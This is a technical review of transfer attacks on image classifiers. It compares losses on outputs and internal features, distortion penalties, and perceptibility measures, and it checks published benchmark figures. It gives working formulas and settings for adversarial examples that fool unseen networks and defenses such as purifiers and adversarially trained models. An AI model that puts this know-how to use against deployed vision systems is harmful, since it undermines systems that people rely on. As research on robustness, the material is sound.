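The published averages for the three losses are 11.6%, 14.8% and 14.5%. They make the Poincaré loss look nearly competitive because they include the surrogate, which the attacker already controls and which accounts for most of that loss's average. On the other networks, the logit loss does more than two and a half times as well as the Poincaré loss, in line with Zhao and colleagues' earlier findings. Wang and colleagues nevertheless write that the Poincaré loss improves on standard logit-based objectives,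 but their own results contradict this. Feature mixing, which attacks the network's internal layers, averages 32.4% over the same twelve columns. The table has no row for plain cross-entropy, so it can't show how much any of the three losses improves on it.

The benchmark lists the calibrations by Weng and colleagues as "logit margin". They beat the logit loss in Weng and colleagues' own experiments on ResNet-50 but score slightly below it in the benchmark. On VGG-16, the gap-based version scored 65.7% in their experiments, against 62.4% for the logit loss, a relative advantage of 5%. The same relative advantage over the benchmark's 22.8% would be about one point. With 1,000 images, the standard error of such a rate is 1.3 points, so the benchmark's results are best read as a tie.

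A real advantage might also have disappeared. Wang and colleagues describe all three calibrations but report only one row of results, and the variants differ considerably. They also recommend newer pretrained weights for the ResNet family, trained with stronger data augmentation and more robust to attack. If they used these weights themselves, their surrogate was a different network from the one on which Weng and colleagues compared their losses. The best temperature could then differ too, because it depends on the scale of a network's logits. If a differently trained ResNet-50 has logits a third as large, T = 5 acts on it like T = 15 on the original, which brings the loss much closer to the logit loss.

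Newer weights might also explain the strangest figure in the table, the logit attack's 57.2% on its own surrogate. Relative cross-entropy should behave almost identically, yet it reached 98.9% on ResNet-50 in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The logit loss has no term that lowers the logits of other classes, so if similar classes rise along with the target, the attack can raise the target's logit for 300 steps and still leave another class on top. The step size is unlikely to be responsible, since 1.6 levels is close to the 2 that Zhao and colleagues used. Missing image transformations might be, since the benchmark's default for this group of attacks is MI-FGSM, and Zhao and colleagues found that targeted attacks with momentum alone transferred poorly.

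## Losses on the internal features of a surrogate network

Every loss discussed so far acts on the network's output scores. An attacker who has the surrogate's weights can instead define a loss on the feature maps of any earlier layer.

The case for choosing a middle layer is that it responds to parts and patterns of objects, many of which other networks trained on the same task probably also need to detect. Early layers detect edges and textures, which reveal little about the class, and the last layers combine features in whatever way best separates the classes for that one network. Two networks needn't represent a part in the same place for an attack to transfer. Channel 40 of a ResNet layer has no counterpart in VGG-16, but if both networks recognize a fox partly by its tail, a perturbation that suppresses the response to the tail in one may well suppress it in the other.

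In *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, Huang, Katsman and colleagues add an argument about perturbation size. A larger perturbation of the image is more visible, so the attacker can enlarge it only a little. The size of the shift in the network's internal features is much less closely tied to visibility, and two equally faint perturbations can shift the features by very different amounts.

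### Enlarging the shift that a first attack found

Their Intermediate Level Attack (ILA) starts from an adversarial example x′ that some other attack has made. Write F(x) for the original image's features at the chosen layer, and x″ for the new image that ILA builds:

d′ = F(x′) − F(x), d″ = F(x″) − F(x)

L = −d″ · d′

Minimizing L pushes the new feature shift as far as possible in the direction of the old one. If the first attack moved two features by (3, 1), repeating that shift gives a dot product of 10. A shift of (6, −1) gives 17 and therefore a lower loss in ILA, even though it points 28 degrees away from the first. Huang and colleagues allow this deviation because they treat the first attack's direction as a hint rather than as the best direction for transfer.

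A flexible version separates length from direction:

L = −α ‖d″‖₂ / ‖d′‖₂ − cos(d″, d′)

In the example, this loss favours (6, −1) over (3, 1) once α exceeds about 0.13. The flexible loss could outperform the plain one, but the best α differed between networks and took a lot of tuning to find.

On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues compared 20 steps of MI-FGSM with 10 steps of MI-FGSM followed by 10 of ILA. They reported accuracy after the attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate, ILA strengthened the attack on the other networks, reducing GoogLeNet's accuracy from 45.1% to 37.7% and DenseNet-121's from 35.1% to 30.4%. It weakened the attack on ResNet-18 itself, where accuracy rose from 5.7% to 11.3%.

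The gain was far larger when the first attack was Carlini–Wagner, with accuracy on SENet-18, another convolutional network, falling from 85.4% to 41.7%. Much of that drop probably comes from larger perturbations, because the Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that works, whereas ILA uses as much of the budget as it can.

### Weighting features by their importance

ILA needs a first attack to set its direction. Without one, an attacker could maximize the distance between the original and the attacked features, but this treats every feature alike. In *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021) argue that networks learn any signal that improves accuracy, including faint noise, and that these noisy features differ between networks, so an attack that distorts them wastes its perturbation budget.

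Their Feature Importance-aware Attack (FIA) therefore weights each feature by how much it contributes to the true class's logit. The gradient of that logit with respect to the features is an obvious weight, but a noisy one. FIA averages it over N copies of the image, each with a random set of pixels blanked out:

Δ = (1/C) Σₙ ∂z_y(x ⊙ Mₙ) / ∂F(x ⊙ Mₙ)

L(x′) = Σ Δ ⊙ F(x′)

Here Mₙ is a mask of zeros and ones, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and C rescales the sum to length 1. Suppose the gradients from two masked copies are 0.5 and 0.7 for a tail feature, and 0.6 and −0.6 for a background texture. The averages are 0.6 and 0, so the texture drops out of the loss even though its individual gradients were just as large. Minimizing L weakens the features that support the true class and strengthens those that count against it. FIA minimizes L with the momentum steps of MI-FGSM.

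Weighting the features matters more than moving the loss to a middle layer. With VGG-16 as the surrogate and ResNet-152 as the target, plain feature distance fooled the target on 73.0% of images, compared with 84.4% for MI-FGSM with cross-entropy and 95.3% for FIA. From Inception-v3 to VGG-16, plain feature distance reached 38.5%, MI-FGSM 38.6% and FIA 71.4%. In a separate comparison, Wang, Guo and colleagues replaced the averaged gradient with the raw gradient of the unmasked image, and transfer fell sharply in every case.

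For ordinary targets, the attack blanked out 30% of the pixels in each of 30 copies of the image. More copies brought diminishing gains, and blanking out half the pixels destroyed too much of the object's structure. Against adversarially trained targets, blanking out 10% worked best.

### Choosing the layer

An attacker cannot find the layer that transfers best by checking which one fools the surrogate most often. In the MI-FGSM experiments by Huang and colleagues, the layer that lowered the surrogate's accuracy most came later in the network than the layer that transferred best, for all four surrogates. They numbered ResNet-18's candidate layers 0 to 6. Attacking layer 6 reduced the surrogate's accuracy to 2.3%, compared with 11.3% for layer 4, but layer 4 transferred best to all three other networks.

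Their rule for finding it uses only the surrogate. For each candidate layer, the attacker runs ILA and then measures, at every layer of the network, how much larger the feature shift has become:

‖d″‖₂ / ‖d′‖₂

Attacks on some layers produce a visible peak in this ratio, and the rule picks the latest such layer. It found the best layer for three of the four surrogates. For GoogLeNet it chose layer 9, which was at most 1.3 percentage points worse than the best layer, layer 3, with MI-FGSM as the first attack. Huang and colleagues based the rule on observation, so it may not hold for very different architectures.

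A poor choice of layer doesn't always ruin the attack. On ResNet-18, ILA transferred better than I-FGSM at every intermediate layer, though by a smaller margin at the wrong ones. FIA is more sensitive to the choice. Wang, Guo and colleagues tested several layers of Inception-v3 and VGG-16 and found that middle layers transferred best. They explain that early layers have not yet formed features tied to the class, while late ones are too specific to the network. They narrowed the choice to a few middle layers, then picked one by experiment. If those experiments included the target networks, the choice used information that a real black-box attacker would lack.

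### Attacking attention maps

Attack on Attention (AoA), introduced in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Attention and the Resulting Dataset DAmageNet* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2020), avoids picking a layer by using heat maps that show how much each pixel contributes to a given class. It computes these maps by tracing relevance backwards from the output through all the layers. This "attention" is unrelated to the attention mechanism in transformers. Networks with quite different architectures tend to produce similar heat maps for the same photograph, so a perturbation that disrupts one network's map might disrupt the others'.

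Write h(x, y) for the heat map of class y, and s for the class that currently ranks second. Chen and colleagues tried several losses, each of which the attack minimizes:

- suppress: ‖h(x, y)‖₁, which shrinks the true class's map
- distract: minus the L1 distance between the current and original maps, each divided by its maximum
- boundary: ‖h(x, y)‖₁ − ‖h(x, s)‖₁
- log boundary: log ‖h(x, y)‖₁ − log ‖h(x, s)‖₁

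The full AoA loss is the log boundary loss minus 1,000 times the cross-entropy. The weight of 1,000 was chosen so that the two terms vary by similar amounts from image to image. The table gives the percentage of images made on ResNet-50 that fooled each target.

| Loss | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 67.8 | 54.2 | 38.7 |
| Margin loss | 66.6 | 54.2 | 39.6 |
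| Suppress | 66.8 | 57.2 | 43.9 |
| Distract | 67.1 | 56.5 | 45.4 |
| Boundary | 50.2 | 49.8 | 34.1 |
| Log boundary | 74.9 | 64.2 | 50.1 |
| AoA | 78.7 | 64.9 | 53.3 |

The spread across five runs was roughly one to five points, so the small differences mean little. Unlike most comparisons in this field, this one stopped every attack once its root-mean-square change passed 7 on the 0-to-255 scale, so AoA's advantage did not come from larger changes.

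Taking logarithms turned the worst loss in the table into one of the best. Chen and colleagues say that heat-map values vary a lot between networks, and that normalizing them may help transfer. Judging by the derivatives, another reason may be that logarithms change the balance between classes, as with the score losses. Without logarithms, the boundary loss gives equal weight to shrinking the true class's map and enlarging the runner-up's. With them, each term's gradient is divided by the size of its own map. If the true class's map has size 10 and the runner-up's has size 1, the attack pushes ten times as hard on the runner-up's.

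AoA kept its advantage when every attack also averaged its gradients over rescaled copies of the image, reaching 80.4% on VGG-19 compared with 69.5% for cross-entropy. Chen and colleagues used this version of AoA on VGG-19 to alter 50,000 ImageNet photographs, which they released as DAmageNet. Each of thirteen undefended networks, including VGG-19, misclassified at least 86% of them. The error rate of one adversarially trained network with denoising blocks rose only slightly, from 32.2% on the unaltered photographs to 35.4% on the altered ones.

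### Separating surrogate-specific features from shared ones

FIA computes its weights once, from masked copies of the original image. A feature that only the surrogate uses can still get a large weight if it survives the masking. *Improving the transferability of adversarial examples through black-box feature attacks* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents the Blackbox Feature-driven Attack (BFA), which computes its weights from the intermediate images of an iterative attack on the surrogate. According to the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, this reduces the influence of features specific to the surrogate and strengthens those that matter to other networks, plausibly because an ordinary attack disrupts the surrogate-specific features first, so the gradients at later images give more weight to the features that still support the true class. BFA also treats positive and negative weights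 separately, while FIA adds them into one sum.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pixel2Feature Attack (P2FA)* that attacks like FIA take many steps in pixel space but amount to a single step in feature space. This is because FIA's loss is linear in the features, so its gradient with respect to them is Δ at every step, however far the image has moved. ILA's loss has the same form, with −d′ in place of Δ. P2FA instead changes the features directly several times, guided by their importance, and then searches for an image that produces the changed features.

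A fixed direction is not necessarily a defect, though. The logit loss also pushes the last layer's features in one fixed direction, wₜ, and it transfers better than cross-entropy, whose direction keeps changing. P2FA's criticism applies more strongly to a middle layer, because the later layers make the relation between features and scores nonlinear, so a feature's importance can change as the attack proceeds.

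### The untargeted results, column by column

The 2026 benchmark computed these attacks on ResNet-50. MI-FGSM with cross-entropy serves as the baseline, and all figures are success rates in percent.

| Tested on | MI-FGSM | ILA | FIA | BFA | P2FA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (surrogate) | 99.9 | 98.7 | 98.0 | 98.4 | 100.0 |
| VGG-16 | 57.9 | 68.7 | 71.2 | 94.1 | 97.9 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 53.4 | 64.6 | 65.8 | 92.3 | 97.6 |
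| Inception-v3 | 37.4 | 33.4 | 40.2 | 84.8 | 84.0 |
| ViT | 14.5 | 12.8 | 12.6 | 52.7 | 43.7 |
| PiT | 22.5 | 23.5 | 19.9 | 73.2 | 64.9 |
| Visformer | 26.2 | 31.9 | 33.2 | 85.8 | 86.0 |
| Swin | 28.1 | 32.1 | 33.1 | 82.3 | 83.2 |
| AT (adversarial training) | 40.6 | 40.0 | 41.1 | 44.6 | 43.9 |
| HGD (denoiser) | 17.9 | 16.2 | 19.2 | 78.0 | 66.3 |
| RS (votes over noisy copies) | 27.4 | 27.1 | 28.0 | 33.0 | 32.2 |
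| NRP (image purifier) | 58.5 | 52.5 | 58.4 | 79.7 | 79.5 |
| DiffPure (diffusion purifier) | 13.3 | 11.3 | 12.1 | 26.0 | 22.2 |
| Mean without ResNet-50 | 33.1 | 34.5 | 36.2 | 68.9 | 66.8 |

The last row is recalculated because some of the published averages don't match their own rows. The published averages, which include the surrogate, are 38.3 for MI-FGSM, 37.7 for ILA and 38.6 for FIA, but averaging the thirteen entries in each row gives 38.3, 39.4 and 41.0. ILA is therefore below the baseline in the published averages but slightly above it when recalculated. BFA's published 71.6 should be 71.1, which doesn't affect the comparison.

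ILA and FIA help most on VGG-16 and MobileNet-v2, where they gain 11 to 13 points. On ViT they score about two points below the baseline, which could be chance with 1,000 images. These results suggest that the middle-layer features they attack are shared more among some convolutional networks than across architectures. BFA and P2FA do much better than ILA and FIA, including on the transformers. P2FA leads on VGG-16 and MobileNet-v2, while BFA leads by 9 points on ViT and by 12 on the denoiser.

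No attack in the table raises the adversarially trained network's error rate much. The rate stays between about 40% and 45%, and it is 39.7% even under I-FGSM, which transfers poorly, so most of these errors are probably on photographs that the network misclassifies without an attack.

FIA did far better in its original tests, where Wang, Guo and colleagues measured 85.3% from ResNet-152 to Inception-v3, against 57.2% for MI-FGSM. In this benchmark, its lead is less than three points with the same budget and number of steps. This may be because the surrogate is a different ResNet, perhaps trained with heavier augmentation, so the best layer and masks may also differ. The masks do seem to matter, since RPA, a variant of FIA that blanks out patches of several sizes instead of single pixels, scores 85.8% on VGG-16 and 35.9% on ViT in the same benchmark.

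MEF, which seeks flat regions of the output loss, averages 75.7% over the same twelve columns, more than BFA or P2FA, so the results for the best feature losses do not show that an attacker needs a loss on internal features. Wang and colleagues warn against such comparisons between categories, because an attacker can combine a feature loss with a better search or with image transformations.

### Targeted attacks and the claim for feature losses

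A targeted feature loss must also build up evidence for the chosen label, because weakening the features of the true class doesn't determine which class replaces it. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) describes an early attack from 2019 that pulled an image's features towards those of a picture from the target class, with little success on ImageNet. *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack Transferability* (2020) trains small auxiliary networks to estimate, at several layers, the probability that the features come from the target class. The attack then raises these estimates together. The attacker doesn't have to choose a single layer, but must train separate auxiliary networks for each target class.

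Feature fine-tuning (FFT) is cheaper. It adapts FIA's weights to a finished targeted example x′, with target label t and true label y, as *Two Heads Are Better Than One* explains:

Δ = Δ(x′, t) − β Δ(x, y)

The attack then takes a few more steps to maximize Σ Δ ⊙ F(x″), which strengthens features of the target class and weakens those of the true class. β is usually 0.2. FFT also uses a later layer than FIA, for instance the end of the third block of ResNet-50, while FIA used the end of the second block of ResNet-152. This makes sense if label-specific features form in later layers than general object features.

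Clean Feature Mixup (CFM) isn't really a feature loss. It keeps a loss on the output but interferes with the network on the way there, by randomly mixing the attacked image's features with those of other, unaltered images. In its simplest form, such a mixture is

(1 − a) · F(x′) + a · F(x_other)

with a random a between 0 and 1. CFM applies the mixing after certain convolutional layers and after every fully connected one. Suppose the attack has built up a canine-shape feature of 6 on its way to "fox", and the mixing adds a picture of a truck with a = 0.5. The canine shape shrinks to 3 and the truck's wheels appear beside it. To win under such conditions, the perturbation needs fox features that stand out against many different competitors. This may offset cross-entropy's focus on one or two close rivals.

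Wang and colleagues conclude from their targeted results that manipulating intermediate features consistently beats manipulating the final logits. Their figures do not support this.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Mean without ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit loss | 57.2 | 22.8 | 19.4 | 2.4 | 11.2 |
| CFM | 99.1 | 54.2 | 46.9 | 21.6 | 32.4 |
| FFT | 97.3 | 11.5 | 6.3 | 1.9 | 6.3 |
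| BFA | 24.8 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |

They cite CFM, FFT and the Poincaré loss as evidence. The Poincaré loss acts on the logits, so it belongs with the logit-based losses in this comparison. FFT doesn't beat the logit loss in any of the twelve columns for models other than the surrogate. BFA, the best of the untargeted feature losses, seldom produces the chosen label even on ResNet-50. Only CFM supports the claim, and its success may owe more to the random mixing than to the layer where it happens. L2T, which transforms the image instead of the features, averages 53.0%.

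FFT improves transfer when it starts from a better adversarial example. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, every attack used random resizing and padding, gradient smoothing and momentum. The attacks without fine-tuning ran for 200 steps, and the others ran for 160 steps plus 10 of fine-tuning. The table shows targeted transfer from ResNet-50. Its last column gives the results for the paper's own refinement, which averages the images along the fine-tuning path.

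| Starting loss and target | No fine-tuning | ILA | FFT | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, VGG-16 | 30.5 | 41.1 | 49.3 | 60.2 |
| Cross-entropy, DenseNet-121 | 44.9 | 61.9 | 60.4 | 66.3 |
| Cross-entropy, Inception-v3 | 3.9 | 9.8 | 9.0 | 13.6 |
| Logit, VGG-16 | 61.9 | 63.6 | 64.1 | 69.3 |
| Logit, DenseNet-121 | 70.0 | 73.5 | 75.3 | 78.6 |
| Logit, Inception-v3 | 9.1 | 15.7 | 15.8 | 18.7 |

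The refinement also replaces single-pixel masks with patches and smooths the weights, so averaging may not deserve all the credit for the last column.

Adding FFT to the logit loss improved the attack for all twelve of the paper's pairs of ordinary surrogates and targets, while cross-entropy with FFT beat the plain logit loss for only five. A feature loss therefore works better as an addition to a good output loss than as a substitute for one. With an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as the surrogate, however, adding FFT lowered the logit attack's success rate on DenseNet-121 from 78.6% to 76.0%.

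The starting example probably explains much of the gap between FFT's 64.1% on VGG-16 here and its 11.5% in the benchmark. The benchmark's default for this group of attacks is MI-FGSM without resizing or padding. Fine-tuning multiplies a weak attack's success rate but still leaves it low. From VGG-16 to ResNet-50, for example, it raised the cross-entropy attack's rate from 0.3% to 2.8%.

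## How distortion terms and confidence margins affect transfer

The loss determines the direction in which an attack moves an image. Transfer also depends on how far the image moves, and a distortion penalty keeps it closer to the original.

In the one-dimensional example with the cat photograph, the surrogate's gap between "cat" and the best other label was 2 − 4s at distance s, so the surrogate's label flips at s = 0.50. Suppose the target's label flips at 0.65 in the same direction. An attack that minimizes distortion stops just past 0.50 and fools the surrogate but not the target. To fool both, it has to go 30% farther, which raises the squared distance from 0.25 to 0.42.

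Far fewer than half of minimal examples transfer, probably because the attack searches for a direction in which the surrogate's boundary is unusually close, and another network's boundary is usually farther away in that direction. Half would transfer if the target's boundary were equally likely to be nearer or farther than the surrogate's.

An attacker can get the extra distance in several ways:

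| What sets the distance | Where the attack stops | Needed to pass 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget ε | s = ε | ε above 0.65 |
| Margin loss with confidence margin κ | s = (2 + κ)/4, if c is large enough | κ above 0.6 |
| Gap without a hinge, penalty weight c | s = 2c | c above 0.325 |
| Two-class cross-entropy, penalty weight c | where loss and penalty balance | c above 0.92 |

Raising the confidence margin κ from 0 to 0.6 moves the hinge from 0.50 to 0.65 and raises the minimum c from 0.25 to 0.325. The binary search for c must also count a run as successful only if it reaches the full margin. Otherwise, the search returns the image closest to the surrogate's boundary.

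Since κ, ε and c all buy distance, an attack may transfer better than another simply because it went farther.

### Raising the confidence margin

In 2016, Carlini and Wagner tested how the confidence margin κ affects transfer between two MNIST networks, each trained on half of the training images. They generated adversarial images on one network with κ from 0 to 40 and tested them on the other. The transfer rate rose linearly until κ reached about 20, then stayed near 100%. They repeated the test on a target with defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened probabilities that another network of the same design assigns to the training images. Transfer to this target reached 100% only at κ = 40.

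These values of κ can't be carried over to other networks, because κ is measured on the scale of the surrogate's logits. The distilled network's logits were about 83 times as large as the ordinary network's, so a margin of 20 on the distilled network would correspond to about 0.24 on the ordinary one.

In *EAD*, Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017) also used an undefended MNIST network to attack a distilled one, and recorded the distortion at each κ. With a random target label, the Carlini–Wagner attack transferred on 1.1% of images at κ = 0, 44.4% at κ = 20 and 87.4% at κ = 40, but only 67.9% at κ = 60. They suggest the optimizer may fail to find an image that satisfies so large a margin. The successful examples at κ = 60 had an average largest pixel change of 0.976 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the attack had almost no room to increase it.

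In the same experiment, I-FGSM transferred on less than 2% of images, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its lack of a κ parameter. But they used the smallest ε that fooled the surrogate on each image, so I-FGSM's adversarial examples also ended up just past the surrogate's decision boundary. A larger ε might have improved transfer, as a larger κ did for the other attacks.

Most transfer attacks on ImageNet now use a fixed perturbation budget and no distortion penalty. Since no penalty reduces the perturbation, the confidence margin κ is of little use, and a hinge loss would only stop the attack before it had used its budget.

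### Penalizing the sum of the changes

The kind of distortion that an attack penalizes also affects transfer. The elastic-net attack, which Chen and colleagues introduced, adds an L1 term to the Carlini–Wagner objective:

minimize c · f(x′) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²

The squared L2 term barely penalises small changes, whereas the L1 term penalises every unit of change equally and so favours a few large changes over many small ones. After each gradient step, the attack sets any change of at most β to zero and shrinks the rest by β, which was 0.001 in the main experiments.

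In white-box attacks on Inception-v3, the L1 term reduced the average L1 distortion from 232 to 69, but the largest change to any pixel value rose from about 8 to 61 out of 255, and the L2 distortion more than doubled.

On the distilled MNIST network, the elastic-net attack's best transfer rate was 98.6%, against 87.4% for Carlini–Wagner. The last three columns of the table show a comparison at equal distortion, with the elastic-net attack's rate at the Carlini–Wagner attack's distortion estimated by interpolating between the published figures for neighbouring values of κ.

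| κ for Carlini–Wagner | Carlini–Wagner | Elastic net, same κ | Same L1 | Same L2 | Same L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 71 | 52 | 30 |
| 30 | 78.1 | 76.3 | 92 | 83 | 64 |
| 40 | 87.4 | 95.2 | 98 | 96 | 87 |

When both attacks use a κ of 20 or 30, the elastic-net attack looks worse, but it also changes the image less. At equal L1 or L2 distortion it does better throughout, while at equal L-infinity distortion it does the same or worse. Which attack is better therefore depends on the norm used to compare them. These estimates are rough because the distortions are averaged over only the examples that fooled the target.

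Chen and colleagues attribute the improved transfer to the shrinking step. This would fit the overfitting explanation if many of the faint changes the step removes were tuned to the surrogate. However, the transfer results come only from MNIST, where most pixels are black or white and a few large changes may matter more than in photographs.

Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, used the same attack on an adversarially trained MNIST network. A public competition had limited changes to 0.3 under L-infinity. Sharma and Chen ignored this limit, which let them make examples that transferred and, in their view, had little visible distortion despite large changes to individual pixels.

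### Transferable Adversarial Perturbations

Zhou, Hou and colleagues, in *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, combine a feature distance with a smoothness term. Their attack, TAP, maximizes this sum within an L-infinity budget of 16 levels:

J(x′, y) + λ Σ_d ‖T(F_d(x′)) − T(F_d(x))‖₂ + η Σᵢ |Rᵢ(x′ − x)|

F_d gives the features at layer d, rescaled from 0 to 1. T takes the square root of each value's magnitude and keeps its sign, which reduces the influence of large values. R is the perturbation smoothed by a 3 by 3 averaging filter. The weights, λ = 0.05 and η = 1,000, were chosen so that each term contributed about equally. The attack took five steps.

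The last term resembles a distortion penalty, but maximizing it rewards larger changes, since doubling every change doubles the reward. It also rewards smoother changes, because three neighbouring changes of +6, −6 and +6 average 2, while three changes of +6 average 6. Zhou and colleagues argue that convolutional filters smooth out rapidly alternating changes layer by layer, so smooth changes are more likely to reach the output of another network.

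With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, TAP reduced VGG-16's accuracy to 29.4%, compared with 66.0% for I-FGSM and 45.9% for MI-FGSM. An adversarially trained Inception-v3 had an accuracy of 60.9% under TAP, 88.2% under I-FGSM and 80.7% under MI-FGSM. TAP had no such advantage with VGG-16 as the surrogate. Inception-v4's accuracy was then 28.1% under TAP and 24.5% under I-FGSM. Zhou and colleagues added the feature term to counter vanishing gradients, and they point out that VGG-16 needs it less because it has fewer layers and much larger gradients.

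They then removed each term in turn, using Inception-v3 as the surrogate:

- The smoothness term alone strengthened the attack on all four adversarially trained networks, but slightly weakened it on Inception-v4 and Inception-ResNet-v2. It also weakened the attack on the surrogate.
- The feature distance alone greatly strengthened the attack on most ordinary networks, but only slightly on the adversarially trained ones.

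The best weights for TAP depend on whether the target network was adversarially trained. Raising λ made the attack stronger against ordinary networks but weaker against adversarially trained ones, while raising η made it stronger against adversarially trained networks.

Some of TAP's lead over I-FGSM may come from larger changes to the pixels. TAP's published algorithm ends by taking the sign of each accumulated change and multiplying it by the full budget, so nearly every pixel value moves by 16 levels. I-FGSM changes many values by less than that. This difference in size can't explain the differences within the ablation if every version ended with the same step.

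The comparison with the Carlini–Wagner attack is less fair. Zhou and colleagues rescaled its perturbations to a size of 16, and VGG-16 still classified 84.9% of the images correctly, compared with 81.3% under random noise with a limit of 16. If the rescaling matched the largest change to any pixel, as the L-infinity budget suggests, an attack that concentrates its changes in few places would have ended with a much smaller total change than TAP.

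### Smooth and low-frequency changes

Newer evidence also favours smooth perturbations, which consist mainly of low spatial frequencies. LI-Boost, from *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025), encourages a perturbation to keep its effect when it shifts slightly across the image. Adding it to MI-FGSM on ResNet-50 improved transfer at every budget from 4/255 to 14/255. At budgets of 8/255, 10/255 and 12/255, MI-FGSM with LI-Boost transferred better than plain MI-FGSM with a budget 2/255 larger. A larger budget therefore can't explain the improvement, though the average change could still differ.

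Smoothness can also serve to hide a perturbation, and then it seems to cost transfer. Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019), in *Smooth Adversarial Examples*, make the perturbation follow the image, so that it's smooth in flat areas but may be noisy in textured ones and sharp across edges. A penalty for this purpose is

μ Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ ‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖²

where rᵢ is the rescaled change at pixel i, and the weight wᵢⱼ is large if pixels i and j are close together and similar in colour. Because such a penalty spreads information slowly across the image, their attack instead smooths the whole perturbation at every step.

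In white-box attacks on Inception-v3, this smoothed version of the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded as often as the original, 99% of the time, with a mean L2 distortion of 3.00 compared with 4.91. When the target was Inception-v3 with a smoothing filter on its input, the smoothed attack succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 82% for the original. Its distortion was also lower there, 2.91 compared with 4.75, which may explain the lower success rate.

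A second pair of attacks gives a better estimate of how much smoothing reduces success. Zhang and colleagues also smoothed the gradients of an L2 version of I-FGSM, and the distortion was about 5.1 with and without smoothing. Smoothing lowered the success rate on the filtered network from 100% to 95%. On an adversarially trained Inception-v3, with a distortion of about 10.2, it lowered the rate from 12% to 1%.

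These results don't contradict the findings for TAP and LI-Boost. Uniform smoothing lets an attack spread broad patterns over the whole image, where they may be easy to see. Smoothing guided by the image restricts changes in flat areas, which may rule out some directions that other networks share.

### Visibility at equal success

In *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured nine aspects of image quality for seven attacks, all with a budget of 16/255 and ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The table shows some of the results. PGD is closely related to I-FGSM, MDCSMEF is MEF with an adaptive step size, and OPS samples many points around the image. The average changes are calculated from the published signal-to-noise ratios, and a lower LPIPS means a smaller perceptual difference.

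| Attack | Success rate (%) | Root-mean-square change (levels) | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 32.0 | 9.5 | 0.155 |
| MI-FGSM | 42.9 | 11.5 | 0.289 |
| MI-FGSM with ST | 44.2 | 8.6 | 0.198 |
| GRA | 74.7 | 11.9 | 0.262 |
| MDCSMEF | 81.2 | 10.0 | 0.214 |
| OPS | 96.1 | 12.5 | 0.293 |

The success rates are averages over eight networks, including the surrogate, ResNet-50. If PGD fools ResNet-50 almost every time, its average success rate on the other seven is about 22%.

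At a fixed budget, PGD has the lowest LPIPS, and Dai and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark of 23 attacks in which almost all looked worse than PGD. They argue that this comparison favours weak attacks. When they varied the budget from 2/255 to 32/255, stronger attacks matched PGD's 32% success rate with much smaller budgets and scored better on the reported quality measures. An attacker who needs a certain success rate can therefore get better image quality from a strong attack with a small budget than from PGD.

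The table is also evidence against the earlier suspicion that momentum transfers better only because it makes larger changes. MI-FGSM does change the image more than PGD, but with ST, an added penalty, it changes the image less than PGD and still succeeds 12 points more often.

ST adds λ‖δ‖∞, a penalty on the largest change to any pixel value, to the objective. Carlini and Wagner had found that plain gradient descent gets stuck on this penalty, so ST keeps a second list of values, which grow where the changes have been large, and subtracts it from each step. The largest change usually still reaches the limit of 16, but Dai and colleagues think that fewer pixel values reach it, which would explain the better quality scores.

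Replacing the L-infinity penalty with an L2 or L1 penalty gave similar success rates, 44.6% and 42.4%, but worse LPIPS scores of 0.258 and 0.241. Each penalty has only one reported result, and the L-infinity version also made the smallest average change, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the penalty's type from the effect of its strength.

At equal success rates, attacks designed to be hard to see caused more perceptual distortion, measured by LPIPS, than strong ordinary attacks. With ViT as the surrogate and a success rate of about 63%, OPS with ST had an LPIPS of 0.042. CAME, which concentrates changes in regions that matter to the classifier, had 0.156, and PS Attack, which uses a model of just-noticeable differences, had 0.320. Most of the advantage of OPS with ST probably comes from OPS, since ST improved LPIPS by an average of only 7% on this surrogate at a budget of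 16/255.

None of these measurements involved human viewers, and some may be biased against strong attacks. FID, for example, compares images by their features in an Inception network, and attacks that transfer well are likely to disturb those features whether or not a person would notice the change. FID rose from 41 for PGD to 143 for OPS, although OPS and MI-FGSM had nearly the same LPIPS.

Adjusting a single attack does involve a trade-off between making changes less visible and keeping transfer high. *AdvAD* (2025) builds the perturbation through a process modelled on diffusion, the gradual denoising used in image generators. Using more steps made the changes less visible but reduced transfer. This is compatible with the findings of Dai and colleagues, since a better attack can improve on both measures even though each attack still has to trade one for the other.

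### Natural-looking attacks and human judgement

Some attacks drop the limit on pixel changes and try to make the altered image look natural, for instance by recolouring a wall. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested three colour-based and three diffusion-based attacks of this kind on 346 people. Each person rated 50 real and 50 altered photographs on a five-point scale for whether they looked modified.

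An attack counted as imperceptible if the average ratings of real and altered images differed by at most 0.2 points. None of the six attacks passed this test. Failing it doesn't prove that people can see the difference, but even the best attack, AdvPP, had a gap much wider than 0.2 points.

Fazlija and colleagues also tested the images on four other networks and found almost no rank correlation between how unaltered the images looked to people and how widely they transferred. For these attacks, a more natural appearance did not clearly reduce transfer. The result may not extend to changes too small to see, because the study included no attacks with a small pixel budget.

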